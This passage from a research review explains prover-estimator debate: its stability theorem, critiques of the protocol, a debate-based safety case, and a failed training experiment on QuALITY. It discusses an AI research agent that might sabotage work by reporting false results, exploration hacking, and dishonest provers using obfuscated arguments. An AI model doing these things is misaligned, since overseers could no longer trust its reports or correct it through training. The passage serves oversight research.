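This works because the estimator gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims. If it treated the ten subclaims as independent, each with a 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true in 35% of draws. The prover could then earn an average of 0.35 by pointing out that this contradicts the original 0.

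### What the theorem guarantees

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose a valid proof has ten steps. The estimator can give the conclusion a 0% chance of being true and each step a 90% chance, so it is wrong by only 10 percentage points on any step the prover picks. If that step also has ten parts, the error on each can shrink to 1 percentage point.

The theorem therefore needs a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most e in the probability of each subclaim changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρe. For the ten-step proof, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this proof with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

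If the estimator is wrong by e about a claim, it can correct itself in the next round and take a penalty for the inconsistency. Otherwise, it must be wrong by at least e/ρ about some subclaim, and the honest prover always picks the subclaim with the largest error. The error can therefore shrink by a factor of at most ρ each round, and this is offset because each round's weight is ρ times the previous one. The estimator can delay the penalty but can't reduce it, and the judge's verdict triggers it in the last round.

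With d for the number of splits, the theorem has two parts. If the honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, it earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any estimator. For every prover strategy, honest or not, some estimator strategy limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η can be as small as desired if the estimator has enough computing power. Wrong answers therefore lower what the prover can earn.

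From this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived a result about Stackelberg equilibria in which the prover commits first. In prover-verifier games, a prover that commits first can gain by revealing nothing, but there it has to argue for "yes" even when the answer is no. Here it chooses its own answer. At every approximate equilibrium of this kind, more than 1 − 5ε of its answers are correct, provided that two conditions hold:

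- The prover knows the answers to its subclaims on all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, and its arguments are stable on all but the same fraction.
- Both players come within ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the best reward they could get.

These margins can be tiny. With ρ = 4, five splits and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers, but ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ is only about 2.4 in a million. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, or about 1,000 here, compared with about 100,000 for random search through ten subclaims per round. For a proof in which every step must be correct, ρ equals the number of steps and the advantage over random search disappears.

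The theorem also gives little guidance on how to train the estimator. Its bound on the compute the estimator needs includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, although a real estimator might need much less compute. The proof constructs a good estimator by gradient descent, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure because each step needs the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. For practical training, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against something close to the best reply.

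### How much of the problem remains

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for other researchers, explains that stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough independent evidence. It leaves open how often claims have that much evidence. If an honest prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol may fail to reward a correct answer, but it still doesn't reward a wrong one.

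In a reply, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was telling honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring both. In Barnes's view, the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, likewise says the earlier one avoids obfuscation only for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions.

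The estimator also has to know roughly what the prover knows. Irving wrote in the same discussion that a much stronger prover could steer the argument in ways the estimator couldn't counter. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) argues that it may be unrealistic to assume equally able models, and studies proofs by a single prover instead.

### What a safety case asks of training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. They had prover-estimator debate in mind. The case depends on four claims:

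- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither model could gain much by adopting any other policy.
- At such an equilibrium, the agent rarely gives wrong answers.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
- A small number of errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theorem addresses the second claim. To establish the first, developers would have to show that suitable models exist, that training has settled, and that it has settled at a global equilibrium rather than a local one. Rewards that level off and outputs that look reasonable would be evidence that training has settled. Showing that the equilibrium is global is much harder. Algorithms can efficiently solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but Buhl and colleagues consider this weak evidence about language models trained by gradient descent.

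Buhl and colleagues also worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reinforce. For example, a prover might never use a good argument, so training could level off without anyone knowing how much reward the prover had passed up. They suggest freezing the prover and training the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that would be some evidence against exploration hacking. But they don't yet know how to rule it out reliably, and they conclude that current techniques can't support a strong safety case of this kind.

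### Guan and Hou's training run

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions from QuALITY, the reading comprehension test that Radhakrishnan and Arnesen and colleagues used in their debate experiments. Both roles started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model but had separate weights. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In each iteration, the models held three debates per question and the estimator was updated. The prover was updated only every fifth iteration, using GRPO with a penalty for moving away from its starting policy.

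The experiment kept the protocol's recursion but changed other parts of the game:

| | Theoretical protocol | Guan and Hou's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the answer to defend? | The prover | A base model, or a draw from the options |
| What trains the estimator? | The prover's reward with the sign reversed | Labels for the subclaims |
| Who judges the last claim? | A person | GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, by majority vote over several checks |

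The estimator's loss was the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the estimator's probability that a subclaim is true, and y is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This loss rewards accurate probabilities, but the game is no longer zero-sum, so the theorem does not apply directly. Brown-Cohen and Irving had warned that the protocol as written might be too restrictive for practical training, so some changes were reasonable.

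Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou don't report what share of the subclaims were true. If it was 60%, calling every subclaim true would have been just as accurate. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes, and its policy barely changed.

Larger models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, did no better. The Brier score still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days. In a sample debate from the trained 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not properly represent the original claim, and the second had little to do with the first. The estimator gave every claim a probability near 0.5, although it could read the passage.

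### Degenerate strategies or no learning?

Guan and Hou's data do not support their abstract's claim that the agents converged to "degenerate strategies" that exploited the estimator or made the debate uninformative. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should have moved away from its starting policy and earned more reward, but theirs did neither. Guan and Hou themselves write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

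An uninformative equilibrium is harder to rule out, since an estimator that always answers 0.5 tells the prover nothing. But a model that can't judge the subclaims may also answer 0.5 without having reached any equilibrium. Training can even encourage this. If half of the labels are 1 and they have no connection to the subclaims, the average Brier score is

0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

which is lowest at p = 0.5. To show that the models had reached an equilibrium, Guan and Hou would have needed to train each side further against a frozen opponent and find that neither could improve.

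One reason to expect weak learning is that the verdict on the last claim also supplied labels for the subclaims that led to it. When those subclaims drifted off topic, a correct verdict on the last claim could mislabel the others. Even when a claim was split sensibly, the labels could be wrong, because one true subclaim doesn't make the whole claim true. The prover also had little time to learn, because it was updated only every fifth iteration, or 20 times in 100 iterations.

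Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale or implementation. In their account, poor subclaims make the judge's verdicts noisier, the noise makes the estimator less accurate, and the less accurate estimator weakens the prover's reward. The models' existing habits then influence them more than the game's incentives do. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not distinguish it from simpler ones. Guan and Hou acknowledge that the models were small, that limited compute kept the debates shallow, and that nothing in training directly rewarded good subclaims. They also did not measure obfuscation, and they say that their results do not refute the protocol.

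Model size probably isn't the whole explanation either. Arnesen and colleagues successfully trained a debater no larger than Guan and Hou's largest model, although their debater didn't have to split claims recursively. Guan and Hou describe comparisons with ordinary debate and with a model that answers directly, but report results only for their own method, with and without training. We therefore can't tell from their experiment whether the estimator made training harder.

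### A better test

Guan and Hou propose fixing one part of the system at a time:

1. Use claims that a program can check, and measure how noisy the judge's verdicts are.
2. Collect subclaims from an untrained prover and keep only those that relate properly to the original claim.
3. Train the estimator on these until its probabilities improve on new subclaims.
4. Freeze the estimator and test whether restricting subclaims to a few types, such as quoting evidence or pointing out a contradiction, makes learning more stable.
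5. Resume joint training, with many estimator updates for each prover update.
6. Test the trained models on long arguments with hidden flaws.

This order would help locate the cause of a failure. For instance, if the estimator can't learn from reliable labels in the third stage, the prover's incentives aren't the cause. Only the last stage tests what the protocol was designed for, and QuALITY is poorly suited to it because its questions are easy for anyone who has read the passage.

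Jacob Pfau, one of Buhl's co-authors, suggested a harder kind of question in the discussion with Barnes. The debaters would argue to a judge about whether a textbook's proof uses a particular theorem, and only they would see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so checking the mathematics would not settle the question. Such questions would test whether honest debaters can find stable arguments when the evidence is mostly about what mathematicians consider natural. Barnes recommended judging such experiments by whether debate reaches the correct answer very reliably, since a method can beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin and still be wrong too often to trust.
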